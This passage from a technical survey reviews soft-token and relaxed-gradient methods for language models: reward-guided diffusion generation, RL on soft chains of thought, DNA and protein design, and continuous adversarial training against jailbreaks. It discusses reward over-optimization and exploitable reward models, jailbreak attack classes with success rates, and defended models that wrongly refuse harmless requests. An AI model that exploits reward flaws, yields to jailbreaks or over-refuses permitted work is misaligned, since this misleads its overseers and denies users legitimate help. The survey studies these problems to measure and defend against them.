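As before, sg blocks the gradient. Where the model is certain, w is near 0 and the input is almost entirely soft. As entropy rises, the sampled hard token gets more weight. The table applies the formula to the simplified embeddings, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the first row, the sampled token is the more likely one.

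| Probabilities at the position | Entropy | Distance between soft and hard | Weight w | Alignment error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 2 equally likely tokens | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 10 equally likely tokens | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 50 equally likely tokens | 3.91 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

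At the confident position in the first row, the blend hardly matters because the soft and hard embeddings nearly coincide. At an uncertain position with 50 equally likely tokens, the sampled token gets 39 percent of the total weight, and the other 49 share the rest. The two errors always add up to the distance between the soft and hard embeddings here, so EntRGi can reduce one only by increasing the other.

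The weight rises slowly because it is measured against the entropy of the entire vocabulary. When two words are about equally likely, the reward model receives a mixture of about 53 and 47 percent. The arch-shaped reward from the two-token example would give this mixture a score of 0.996, although each word alone scores 0. EntRGi therefore does little about the simplest case in which soft and hard rewards disagree.

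### Does the reward model's error grow with distance?

The method assumes that the reward model becomes steadily less reliable as its input moves away from real tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues support this with intuition rather than measurements. The assumption is plausible near real tokens, since a small change in a network's input usually changes its output only slightly. There are several reasons to doubt it further away.

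The distance between a mixture and its nearest token doesn't reflect what the tokens mean. A mixture of "good" and "great" may be as far from the nearest token as a mixture of "safe" and "unsafe", but only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" determines whether the answer is acceptable. The error may also change abruptly. Wu, Lu and colleagues found that language models soon treat a mixture much like its heaviest token. The reward models used with EntRGi are adapted language models, and if they do the same, their scores could stay accurate until two tokens have nearly equal weight, then jump when the other token becomes the heavier one.

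In an ablation, Tejaswi and colleagues replaced the entropy weight with one based on the distance between the hard and soft embeddings. On RewardBench 2, a set of varied prompts, the average reward was 1.99 with distance weights and 2.20 with entropy weights. This is indirect evidence against the assumption that distance determines the reward model's error, because distance weights should then have worked at least as well. Tejaswi and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to compare across positions and texts. However, they also scaled the distance weights by the largest distance in each text, so the test doesn't isolate the assumption.

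A direct test would replace tokens in finished texts with mixtures at various distances, then compare the reward of each mixture with the average reward of its discrete alternatives.

### Results with Dream and LLaDA

Tejaswi and colleagues used Dream-7B to generate four answers to each prompt, each up to 128 tokens long. The table gives results on RewardBench 2 at two sampling temperatures. "Best" and "average" refer to the four answers' scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that guided generation. LMUnit is a separate 72-billion-parameter model that rates answers from 1 to 5. All scores are for finished text in hard tokens.

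| Guidance | Best, 0.1 | Average, 0.1 | LMUnit, 0.1 | Best, 0.7 | Average, 0.7 | LMUnit, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.74 | 2.99 | 1.38 | 4.15 |
| Soft only | 2.19 | 1.62 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 2.23 | 4.22 |
| Straight-through | 2.95 | 1.47 | 4.19 | 3.62 | 1.80 | 4.22 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 1.62 | 4.22 | 3.91 | 2.20 | 4.25 |

Reward gradients clearly improved the hard text, even when the reward model received only mixtures at the undecided positions. At a temperature of 0.1, the straight-through method scored higher than the soft-only method on the best of four answers but lower on average, and the other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. Differences in variety may explain this. The soft-only method adds no randomness to its updates, so its four answers are much alike at a low temperature. The other two methods sample hard tokens for every update, which makes their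 answers more varied and raises the best of four.

At a temperature of 0.7, where every method's answers varied, the best answers from soft-only guidance were better than those from the straight-through method on all three benchmarks and with all three sizes of reward model. If alignment error were the only factor, the straight-through method would be expected to do better, since a higher temperature moves the soft embeddings further from real tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues conclude that straight-through gradients become inaccurate when entropy is high.

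EntRGi also beat the straight-through method in all nine of these comparisons, but its advantage over soft-only guidance was small. Its best answers scored higher than those from soft-only guidance in six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. Its LMUnit ratings differed from those of soft-only guidance by −0.02 to +0.04, about the size of the standard errors. Each rating averages LMUnit's answers to five questions about the text, only one of which concerns harmful content.

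The benefit may come from using softer inputs overall rather than from choosing where to use them. Tejaswi and colleagues tested the choice by reversing the weights, so that uncertain positions got softer inputs than confident ones. The average reward on RewardBench 2 fell to 1.79, about the same as with the straight-through method. But most entropies are far below the maximum, so reversing the weights also makes nearly every position harder. At the position with 50 equally likely tokens, for example, w rises from 0.38 to 0.62. A fixed weight equal to EntRGi's average would be a better control.

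With three updates per token, EntRGi ran at about half the speed of generating four answers without guidance. With one update, the speeds were equal, and in a test on 32 prompts the best EntRGi answer scored 2.64, compared with 2.49 without guidance. With a smaller reward model, the best unguided answer scored higher, at 1.89 compared with 1.77 for EntRGi. EntRGi's average score was higher in both cases.

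More updates can raise the reward without improving the text. On RewardBench 2, going from one update to five raised the best reward from 3.74 to 4.90, while the LMUnit rating rose only from 4.27 to 4.29. Tejaswi and colleagues warn of over-optimization beyond four updates. The evidence for a decline comes only from RM-Bench, where the average LMUnit rating across the three reward models fell from 4.12 with four updates to 4.03 with five.

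Like GRADE, the method needs the language model and the reward model to share a vocabulary. Dream-7B's vocabulary is nearly the same as the reward models', but about half of the tokens of LLaDA-8B, another diffusion language model, have no counterpart in the reward models' vocabulary. Tejaswi and colleagues set the embeddings of the unmatched tokens to zero. Guidance still beat choosing the best of several unguided answers, and EntRGi did better than the other guidance methods.

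### Training on the guided text

Guidance improves one answer at a time and leaves the model as it was. To make the improvement permanent, Tejaswi and colleagues propose a training recipe called RGRL:

1. Write several answers to each prompt, using reward gradients to adjust the logits.
2. Keep the finished answers as ordinary hard text.
3. Train the diffusion model on that text.

The relaxed gradient affects only which texts the model trains on, so the final training target isn't relaxed. Inaccurate guidance may lead to poor texts, but the model can't learn to produce a token mixture that scores well only as a mixture, which can happen with GRADE's soft version.

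Tejaswi and colleagues compared RGRL with diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion language models, over 500 training steps and three runs. The largest relative improvement in reward they report is 70 percent, for Dream-7B on WildChat-IF, a set of real user prompts. RGRL's reward there was 0.90 higher than diffu-GRPO's.

The percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would leave comparisons between answers unchanged but shrink the improvement to about 14 percent. The difference of 0.90 is more informative. If the reward model was trained on pairs of answers in the usual way, a difference of that size corresponds to about a 71 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

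That is still the reward model's estimate, and the same model guided the writing. Discrete text can also exploit flaws in a reward model, as the mouth clicks in DiffRO's speech did, and training on such text would make the exploit permanent. RGRL reached its rewards about 1.6 times faster than diffu-GRPO in the best case but was slower in the three other settings that Tejaswi and colleagues timed. Its advantage was smaller where the model's initial reward was high.

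### Test-time search in left-to-right models

Reward gradients can also guide a left-to-right model if it first writes a complete draft. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the logits of every token in the draft by gradient descent with the straight-through estimator. The objective combines the reward with the draft's log probability under the original model, to discourage reward hacking. The program then samples the next token from the adjusted logits. If this changes the token, the model writes a new continuation, and the program accepts the change only if the new discrete text has a higher reward. It rejected 29 to 40 percent of the proposed changes, compared with about 66 percent when the proposals came from ordinary resampling. The relaxed gradient was therefore useful but wrong often enough to need checking. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct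 solved 80.4 percent with this method and 77.8 percent when the reward model chose the best of eight answers. On AIME25, a harder set, it solved 20.0 percent with this method and 22.5 percent with a majority vote among eight answers.

### DRAKES and the design of DNA and proteins

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRAKES, a method that backpropagates a reward through a diffusion model's generation steps to update the model's parameters directly. At each step, the model receives a Gumbel-softmax mixture from the previous step. Only the finished sequence passes through the straight-through estimator, so the reward model scores discrete tokens. Wang, Uehara and colleagues report that using the estimator improved the results, which they attribute to inputs that better match the reward model's training data.

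The trained model then generates sequences of discrete tokens. DRAKES tests whether a model that learned from token mixtures in its context still works without them, although with DNA the model chooses among only four letters.

To limit over-optimization, the objective includes a KL penalty with weight α. In theory, the best model under this objective produces each sequence x with a probability proportional to

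exp(reward(x) / α) × original probability of x

A sequence the original model would never generate therefore stays impossible. But the penalty used for DNA was very weak, at α = 0.001. Taken literally, the formula multiplies a sequence's probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each additional point of reward, which would outweigh almost any difference in the original model's probabilities. The limited length of training probably also kept the model from drifting too far.

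In the DNA experiment, the model generated 200-letter sequences meant to switch on genes in a human liver cell line. Wang, Uehara and colleagues trained two reward models, each on a different half of the chromosomes, and used one for fine-tuning and the other for evaluation. They also used an independent classifier to predict whether the cell could access the DNA, which is necessary for the sequence to work. Similarity is the correlation between how often each three-letter pattern occurs in the generated sequences and how often it occurs in the most active natural ones.

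| Model | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| DRAKES without the KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |

The model without the penalty looks best when judged only by predicted activity, even though that score comes from the evaluation model. Wang, Uehara and colleagues explain that different chromosomes contain many similar regions, so splitting the data by chromosome did not make the two reward models fully independent. The accessibility classifier and the comparison with natural DNA revealed the problem.

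In the protein experiment, the model received a three-dimensional shape and generated a chain of amino acids that should fold into it and be stable. DRAKES raised the share of proteins that met both conditions from 34.4 to 78.6 percent. Without the KL penalty, every protein was predicted to be stable, but only 34.1 percent were predicted to fold into the right shape. All these results are computer predictions, and Wang, Uehara and colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work.

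Ablations by Wang, Uehara and colleagues agree with some earlier findings about relaxed training. They lowered the relaxation temperature over the course of generating each sequence, but a constant temperature worked about as well. The length of the backward pass mattered more. Backpropagating through the last 50 of the 128 steps gave the 92.5 percent accessibility in the table. Using 75 steps reduced it to 52.8 percent, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimizing through a long chain. Using only 25 gave 95.9 percent, but the sequences looked less like natural ones.

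*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) objects that DRAKES requires a differentiable reward and a lot of memory for large models. The paper's alternative, SEPO, uses a policy gradient.

Wang, Uehara and colleagues also used DRAKES to train a small diffusion language model to avoid toxic language. The model wrote 20 tokens at a time, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward, scoring less toxic text higher. After 100 training steps, the average score had risen from 7.00 to 10.04, compared with 9.82 for the best method that guided generation without fine-tuning the model. This experiment is closer to safety behavior than the others, and the improvement appeared in discrete text. But the scores appear to come from the classifier used in training, and the test included neither a second judge nor a measure of fluency. The higher scores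 could therefore reflect safer writing, or short texts that happen to score well on that classifier.

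## Reinforcement learning on soft chains of thought

GRADE, DiffRO and DRAKES require a differentiable reward, which a program that marks math answers right or wrong can't provide. Butt and colleagues therefore trained language models on soft tokens with a policy gradient. Their models reason in soft tokens and write the final answer in hard ones, and the reward depends only on that answer. No reward model receives a mixture of tokens, so a mismatch between relaxed and discrete tokens can arise only through the model's own context. Experiments of this kind have measured accuracy on math, logic, science and coding problems, but not honesty or refusal.

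### How noise makes soft reasoning trainable

Policy gradients need varied outputs with known probabilities, and plain mixtures offer neither. The same question always produces the same chain of mixtures, and a mixture has no probability for training to raise. Butt and colleagues solve both problems by adding Gaussian noise to the mixture's embedding:

ẽ = pE + σ × noise

The model receives ẽ as its next input. Since the noise is normally distributed, the log probability of each noisy token is easy to compute:

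log π(ẽ) = −‖ẽ − pE‖² / (2σ²) + constant

When a chain of thought leads to an above-average reward, the update moves each predicted mixture toward the noisy point that the chain used. The update treats the earlier noisy tokens as fixed, so gradients don't run back through the whole chain. Coconut backpropagates through its chain of hidden states, which limited it to six steps, while Butt and colleagues trained on chains of up to 512 tokens.

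They compared three forms of training:

- Hard training samples ordinary tokens at a temperature of 1.
- Soft training uses mixtures at a softmax temperature of 0.5, plus noise.
- Fuzzy training lowers that temperature to 0.0001, so each input is almost exactly the embedding of the most probable token, plus noise.

The noise was about a third of the typical size of an embedding. In tests of fuzzy training, noise as large as the embeddings worked at least as well, but noise three times as large as the embeddings reduced accuracy below that of the untrained model. Adding the noise to the logits or the last hidden layer instead mostly failed.

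Butt and colleagues trained two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each setting. For each question, the model wrote 32 chains of thought, each with an answer. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the right format earned 10, and anything else earned nothing.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Llama 3B solved with a single answer after training on MATH. Each column is one of six ways to decode the reasoning. Soft and fuzzy decoding include the noise when sampled but not when greedy. The model always decoded the answer greedily.

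| Training | Hard, greedy | Hard, sampled | Fuzzy, greedy | Fuzzy, sampled | Soft, greedy | Soft, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 45.0 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 65.2 |
| Hard | 80.0 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| Fuzzy | 79.6 | 68.5 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| Soft | 76.8 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

Butt and colleagues conclude that hard decoding generally works best, however the model was trained. Their results support this for greedy decoding. They trained five kinds of soft model, which differ in the starting model or training data, and tested each on three sets of math problems. Greedy hard decoding beat greedy soft decoding in twelve of the fifteen combinations, tied in two and lost in one. Its average advantage across all fifteen was 1.1 points. They chose the best version of each soft model by its accuracy with noise-free soft reasoning, so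 the selection didn't favor hard tokens.

Sampling gives the opposite result. In the table, the soft-trained model solves 74.8 percent of the problems with noisy soft reasoning and 70.7 percent with sampled hard reasoning. Soft sampling was more accurate in twelve of the fifteen combinations. The three exceptions all involve Llama 8B, which lost much more accuracy to the Gaussian noise than the smaller models did.

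The skill carries over almost completely to greedy text, but less well to sampled text. Part of the difference comes from the temperatures. If the model gives a harmful token a probability of 1 percent at each of 100 reasoning steps, sampling at a temperature of 1 will select at least one such token in 63 percent of chains. At the soft training temperature of 0.5, the same token makes up only about 0.01 percent of each mixture, so training does little to suppress it. Hard training samples at a temperature of 1, and any harmful token it draws can lower the reward. This probably explains why the hard-trained model scores only 0.3 points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, while the soft-trained model scores 6.1 points lower.

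Soft training raised hard accuracy over the untrained model by 25.7 points under sampling and 5.4 points under greedy decoding. The gain was larger under sampling because the untrained model started much lower there. Butt and colleagues note that a temperature of 1 is too high to get the best single answer from the untrained, soft-trained and fuzzy-trained models. They did not test hard sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which would be a fairer match for soft training.

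### More varied answers

Randomness is more useful when a model can try a problem several times. Pass@32 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. For the same Llama 3B models, decoded with hard tokens at a temperature of 1, it was:

| Training on MATH | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 82.0 | 52.3 |
| Hard | 96.7 | 78.7 | 49.3 |
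| Fuzzy | 97.6 | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| Soft | 97.8 | 82.2 | 55.8 |

Soft training beat hard training on all three tests. On MATH-500 it only matched the untrained model, so its advantage there came from keeping variety that hard training lost. In all fifteen combinations, the soft-trained models had a higher pass@32 with hard tokens than with soft ones. Qwen benefited less from soft training, and its pass@32 on OlympiadBench was lower after soft training (58.5) than after hard training (61.1).

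To explain these results, Butt and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's predictions during reasoning. When the untrained Llama models sampled hard tokens, their entropy rose sharply as the chain grew. An unlikely token probably makes the model less certain about what follows, so the next token is more likely to be poor too. After hard training, entropy stayed low throughout the chain, which Butt and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Soft and fuzzy training left the original pattern roughly unchanged.

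This fits both results, since high entropy makes a single sample less reliable but 32 samples more varied. Qwen's results also support the explanation. Its entropy didn't rise under sampling even before training, and after fuzzy training on MATH, sampling instead of greedy decoding lowered its GSM8K accuracy by only 2.8 points, compared with 11.1 for Llama 3B.

Soft and fuzzy training may preserve the variety because both explore by adding noise to embeddings, whereas hard training directly raises the probability of particular tokens it has sampled. This difference could matter more than mixing tokens, because fuzzy training preserved much of the variety with almost no mixing.

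### Did soft training generalize better?

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt and colleagues trained Llama 8B on GSM8K, then tested it on the harder problems in MATH-500. They conclude that soft and fuzzy training appear to bring "more generalization". The table gives the hard-decoding scores for Llama 8B and for Llama 3B after the same training.

| Training on GSM8K | 8B, greedy | 8B, sampled | 3B, greedy | 3B, sampled |
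|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard | 20.2 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| Fuzzy | 44.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 | 32.4 |
| Soft | 44.7 | 34.8 | 43.5 | 37.2 |

Under greedy decoding, the soft-trained 8B model scored more than twice as high as the hard-trained one, but only 0.3 points higher than the untrained one. Soft training avoided the damage caused by hard training, but it added no measurable skill. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 82.6 percent both before and after soft training. The sampled score on MATH-500 rose by 3.7 points, but the model may only have sampled its existing knowledge more reliably.

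The smaller model provides better evidence of generalization. Soft training on GSM8K raised its greedy score on MATH-500 by 5.5 points, while hard training lowered it by 3.4. But when the training problems came from MATH itself, hard training scored 49.1 percent on MATH-500 and soft training scored 44.5. Soft training may change a model less, which would limit both the damage and the gain. Comparing hard-trained and soft-trained models that have changed by the same amount would test this.

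Butt and colleagues also tested the models on general knowledge and common sense. Accuracy barely changed with any form of training, so they looked at the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. On ARC, a set of science questions, hard training on MATH raised it from 2.86 to 3.19 for Llama 3B, while soft training raised it only to 2.92. For Qwen, soft training raised it from 4.67 to 5.49, nearly as much as hard training (5.62), though the soft runs varied widely. Fuzzy training raised it only to 4.74. The claim that this kind of training preserves the original model therefore holds better for fuzzy tokens than for soft ones.

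### Do the models use the whole mixture?

Wu, Lu and colleagues offer a possible reason for the easy transfer to greedy text, having found that a language model soon treats a mixture much like its heaviest token. They also collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B, a model trained only on hard tokens, and compared its next prediction after the full mixture, the most probable token alone and the second most probable token alone. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the one after the top token in most cases, but often almost completely different from the one after the second token.

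If each mixture acts like its top token, soft reasoning without noise follows nearly the same path as greedy decoding. Wu, Lu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall", because the model keeps reinforcing its first preference. In the three 32-billion-parameter models they tested, the average accuracy of soft reasoning was within 2.6 points of that of greedy decoding. The text formed by taking the top token from each soft step was also much closer to the greedy text than ordinary samples were, although it gradually drifted away.

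If this explanation is right, switching between soft and greedy hard reasoning should matter little, whichever form a model trained on. Butt and colleagues did find small differences, with hard tokens having an average advantage of 1.1 points for soft-trained models and 0.4 for hard-trained ones. If soft training had taught the models to use the less likely tokens in a mixture, the soft-trained models should have lost the most accuracy without those tokens, but they did slightly better. Fahes and colleagues saw the same pattern after soft teacher forcing.

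The explanation also fits the weaker transfer to sampled text, since sampling often selects a token other than the heaviest, but other explanations fit too. At a temperature of 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 and a single competitor already receives 99 percent of the weight. Many of the mixtures may have been so close to hard tokens that the model had little besides the heaviest token to use. Gaussian noise also makes it harder to store information in the exact weights of a mixture, as it did for agents that communicated through softened messages. Measuring transfer only at steps where two tokens had similar weights would help separate these explanations.

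Models don't entirely ignore the rest of the mixture, since before any training Llama 3B scored lower with soft reasoning than with greedy hard decoding, by 3.0 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on OlympiadBench.

### Mixtures of a few tokens

*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) avoids Gaussian noise by mixing only a few tokens, usually two. One version takes the most probable tokens and gives them random weights that average to the model's probabilities. The other draws distinct tokens at random and weights them by probability. Both use GRPO and approximate the probability of a mixture, because calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute. The first version updates the probability of one token from each mixture, and the second updates the probabilities of all the tokens in it.

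Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on ten kinds of reasoning problem, with three seeds for each. The table shows accuracy on five of the ten kinds after training with groups of ten answers.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Random weights | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| Family relationships | 43.2 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Graph coloring | 25.2 | 36.1 | 23.2 |
| Number sequences | 61.0 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
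| Self-reference puzzles | 30.4 | 24.5 | 16.2 |

At least one version of the method beat ordinary GRPO on seven of the ten tasks. Both versions did worse on number sequences and self-reference puzzles, and Jain and Rappazzo suspect that such tasks need precise steps, which mixtures disturb. Mixing more tokens also lowered accuracy in math. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.6 percent with two tokens, compared with 71.7 percent for ordinary GRPO, but the advantage disappeared with eight tokens.

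Jain and Rappazzo write that they use standard hard-token decoding and treat mixtures mainly as a training device. If so, the large gain in integration is good evidence that training on mixtures can improve hard-token output. They don't report results for the same models with soft decoding, so the discretization gap is unknown. The decoding method is also less clear at higher temperatures, where they attribute one version's stability to random weights on a fixed set of tokens. Those weights would matter only if the models also mixed tokens during testing. Scores for every method may be somewhat high because they come from the best of about twenty checkpoints, each apparently evaluated on only 100 problems.

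They also point out that it is difficult to reward the quality of the reasoning itself when it consists of mixtures of tokens, because a judge needs text to read. This limit matters for training other behavior. They suggest sampling one token from each mixture to produce a readable version, but the reward would then apply to text the model had not used.

### Keeping the reasoning soft

Other researchers keep the mixtures after training. *SofT-GRPO* builds on the work of Wu, Lu and colleagues, who add Gumbel noise so that the token with the most weight in a mixture is not always the most probable one. SofT-GRPO treats this noise as the model's random action. It stores each noisy logit during training and computes how likely an updated model would be to produce the same value. Training can then adjust the token probabilities directly when an answer is good.

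The paper objects that Butt and colleagues' Gaussian noise makes this kind of credit assignment impossible. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so different mixtures can have the same embedding, and a noisy embedding almost never matches any mixture of a few tokens. Their policy gradient is still correct, because it requires only the probability of the noisy embedding that the model received, which the Gaussian formula gives exactly. The objection is stronger as an explanation of slow learning. Replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise on the token probabilities lowered SofT-GRPO's average accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 61.4 to 53.8 percent.

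The main tests covered five sets of math problems. The table gives averages for single answers and for pass@32. "Hard" means sampled hard tokens. The last column of each group shows SofT-GRPO with soft reasoning.

| Starting model | Single: GRPO, hard | Single: GRPO, soft | Single: SofT-GRPO | Pass@32: GRPO, hard | Pass@32: GRPO, soft | Pass@32: SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.3 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
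| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 |

The paper reports no hard-decoded scores for the models trained with SofT-GRPO, so it doesn't show whether their skill would carry over to hard tokens. In the other direction, models trained on hard tokens lost at most 1.0 point when they reasoned in soft ones, which again suggests that the two forms are nearly interchangeable.

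Soft and hard tokens may be interchangeable here because SofT-GRPO's soft tokens are nearly discrete. The method sets the relaxation temperature to 0.1. Even when two tokens are equally likely, both keep at least a tenth of the weight in only about 11 percent of draws, and the other draws are close to ordinary samples. Hard sampling with the same settings would probably score about as well, and one more test would show whether it does. Training collapsed at slightly higher temperatures, so the method's success is weak evidence about softer mixtures.

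For single answers, SofT-GRPO's average advantage over ordinary GRPO is 0.13 points, too small to matter. Its pass@32 advantage is larger, at 2.2 points, but benefiting from it requires a way to check which of the 32 answers is right. When the most common answer was used instead, in a test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four of the datasets, SofT-GRPO scored 71.4 percent, GRPO 65.7 and the model without either kind of training 71.1. As in Butt and colleagues' experiments, the method mainly preserved variety that hard training lost. Entropy fell almost to zero with GRPO but stayed stable or rose with SofT-GRPO.

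The choice of decoder also affects the SofT-GRPO paper's comparison with Butt and colleagues. The paper reports that, with Llama 3B, SofT-GRPO scored 77.6 percent on GSM8K and 47.2 on MATH-500, while Butt and colleagues' method scored 75.5 and 41.3 using noisy soft reasoning. With greedy hard decoding, the same soft-trained models from Butt and colleagues scored 77.9 and 44.7, which removes SofT-GRPO's advantage on GSM8K and more than halves it on MATH-500. SofT-GRPO's scores are averages over sampled soft reasoning, so a full comparison would need both decoders for both methods.

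*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong et al., 2026) reports a clearer benefit from keeping the chain of thought soft. At each step, the model independently draws several tokens and combines their embeddings. The mixture's probability is the product of the draws' probabilities, so GRPO can train on it without Gaussian or Gumbel noise. When the model is certain, all the draws are the same token and the input is an ordinary hard token.

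DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.0 percent of MATH-500 problems when trained with this method, compared with 74.1 percent when trained with GRPO on hard tokens. But the same model reached 76.5 percent without further training when it reasoned with Wu, Lu and colleagues' noisy mixtures, so more than half of the advantage could come from soft decoding rather than soft training.

A limit on response length may explain much of that. Tang and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and the untrained model solved 71.6 percent with hard reasoning. The SofT-GRPO tests allowed the same model up to 32,768 tokens, and it solved 93.6 percent with hard reasoning and 93.3 percent with noisy soft reasoning. The shorter limit probably cut off many correct solutions and favored methods that reason more briefly, which Tang and colleagues found their method did. Testing their trained model with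 hard tokens and a longer limit would show how much of its skill depends on the mixtures.

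## Safety training on continuous inputs, tested on discrete text

Some defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test whether it does. They apply the relaxation only to the user's request, not to the model's output. Training shifts the embeddings of a harmful request and teaches the model to respond with an ordinary refusal in discrete tokens.

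The experiments can therefore show whether refusals learned on inputs that no user could type also occur with real text. They can't show whether a behavior rewarded in soft outputs persists under hard decoding, because the model never produces soft outputs. This training affects only one of the four places where a mismatch can arise, the model's context, and changes only the part the user wrote. The shifted embeddings also differ from soft tokens because they can be any point near a real token, including points that no mixture of tokens can produce.

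### The training objective

Earlier defenses searched for effective jailbreaks in hard tokens during training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that this search is costly, which limits how efficiently a model can train on its results. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced it with a search over embeddings. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The training program takes these steps:

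1. Find a shift δ of the request's embeddings that makes the harmful reply more likely, without moving any token's embedding further than a set distance.
2. Update the model so that the safe reply becomes more likely after the shifted request and the harmful reply less likely.
3. Train the model on ordinary conversations with no shift.

The last two steps minimize

loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

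where x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The first two terms teach refusal, and the third protects usefulness. An earlier discrete method had needed such a term to stop the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request. They also limited the first two terms, because models that trained too hard on the second one generally stopped answering harmless requests.

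The search for δ takes ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model, whereas the discrete method needed 2,570 passes for one attack. A variant called CAPO discourages the model from drifting too far from the original by comparing the two models' probabilities. It needs no ordinary conversations for training.

### How far refusal carried over

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests, using several kinds of attack made of real text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training with the three-term loss. The last column shows the percentage of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

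| Model | Suffix attacks | Search-based jailbreaks | Model-written jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

Refusal carried over well to suffix attacks and search-based jailbreaks, but much less reliably to jailbreaks written by another model. The shifts were essential. Training Gemma and Phi-3 with the CAPO loss but no shifts changed the success rate of suffix attacks by only 2.5 points, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3. Training with shifts lowered it by 52.5 points for Gemma and 25 for Phi-3.

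Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with only four data points, so the correlation is weak evidence that one kind of robustness predicts the other in general.

Phi-3 refused about a third of the harmless requests after training with the three-term loss, but only 10 percent after CAPO, which also reduced all three attack rates in the table to zero. Standard knowledge tests can miss these refusals because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. With the template, a trained version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions that the original model had attempted.

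The models learned to respond partly to how a request was phrased. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models sometimes refused a command but accepted the same request phrased differently, whether or not the request was harmful.

### Adding discrete prompts

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps when they tried more classes of attack. Their MixAT method keeps the continuous shift δ, but in half of the training batches it applies δ to a reworded version of the harmful request, so the search for δ starts from a different region of the embedding space.

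The next table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of test prompt, including the plain request, succeeded. "Discrete only" means training on reworded requests without a shift. The numbers in parentheses are the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered. Models tend to refuse these requests by mistake.

| Model | No defense | Continuous only | Discrete only | MixAT |
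|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 (98.8) | 67.5 (50.0) | 77.5 (94.0) | 15 (74.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 (98.0) | 82.5 (48.4) | 70 (84.4) | 25 (40.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 (99.2) | 92.5 (52.4) | 85 (71.6) | 15 (40.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 (98.8) | 82.5 (42.0) | 100 (92.0) | 7.5 (47.2) |

MixAT made models much more robust than either kind of training alone. Alternating between continuous and discrete examples without combining them left 22.5 percent of requests vulnerable on Zephyr and 37.5 percent on Llama, and MixAT did better on both models.

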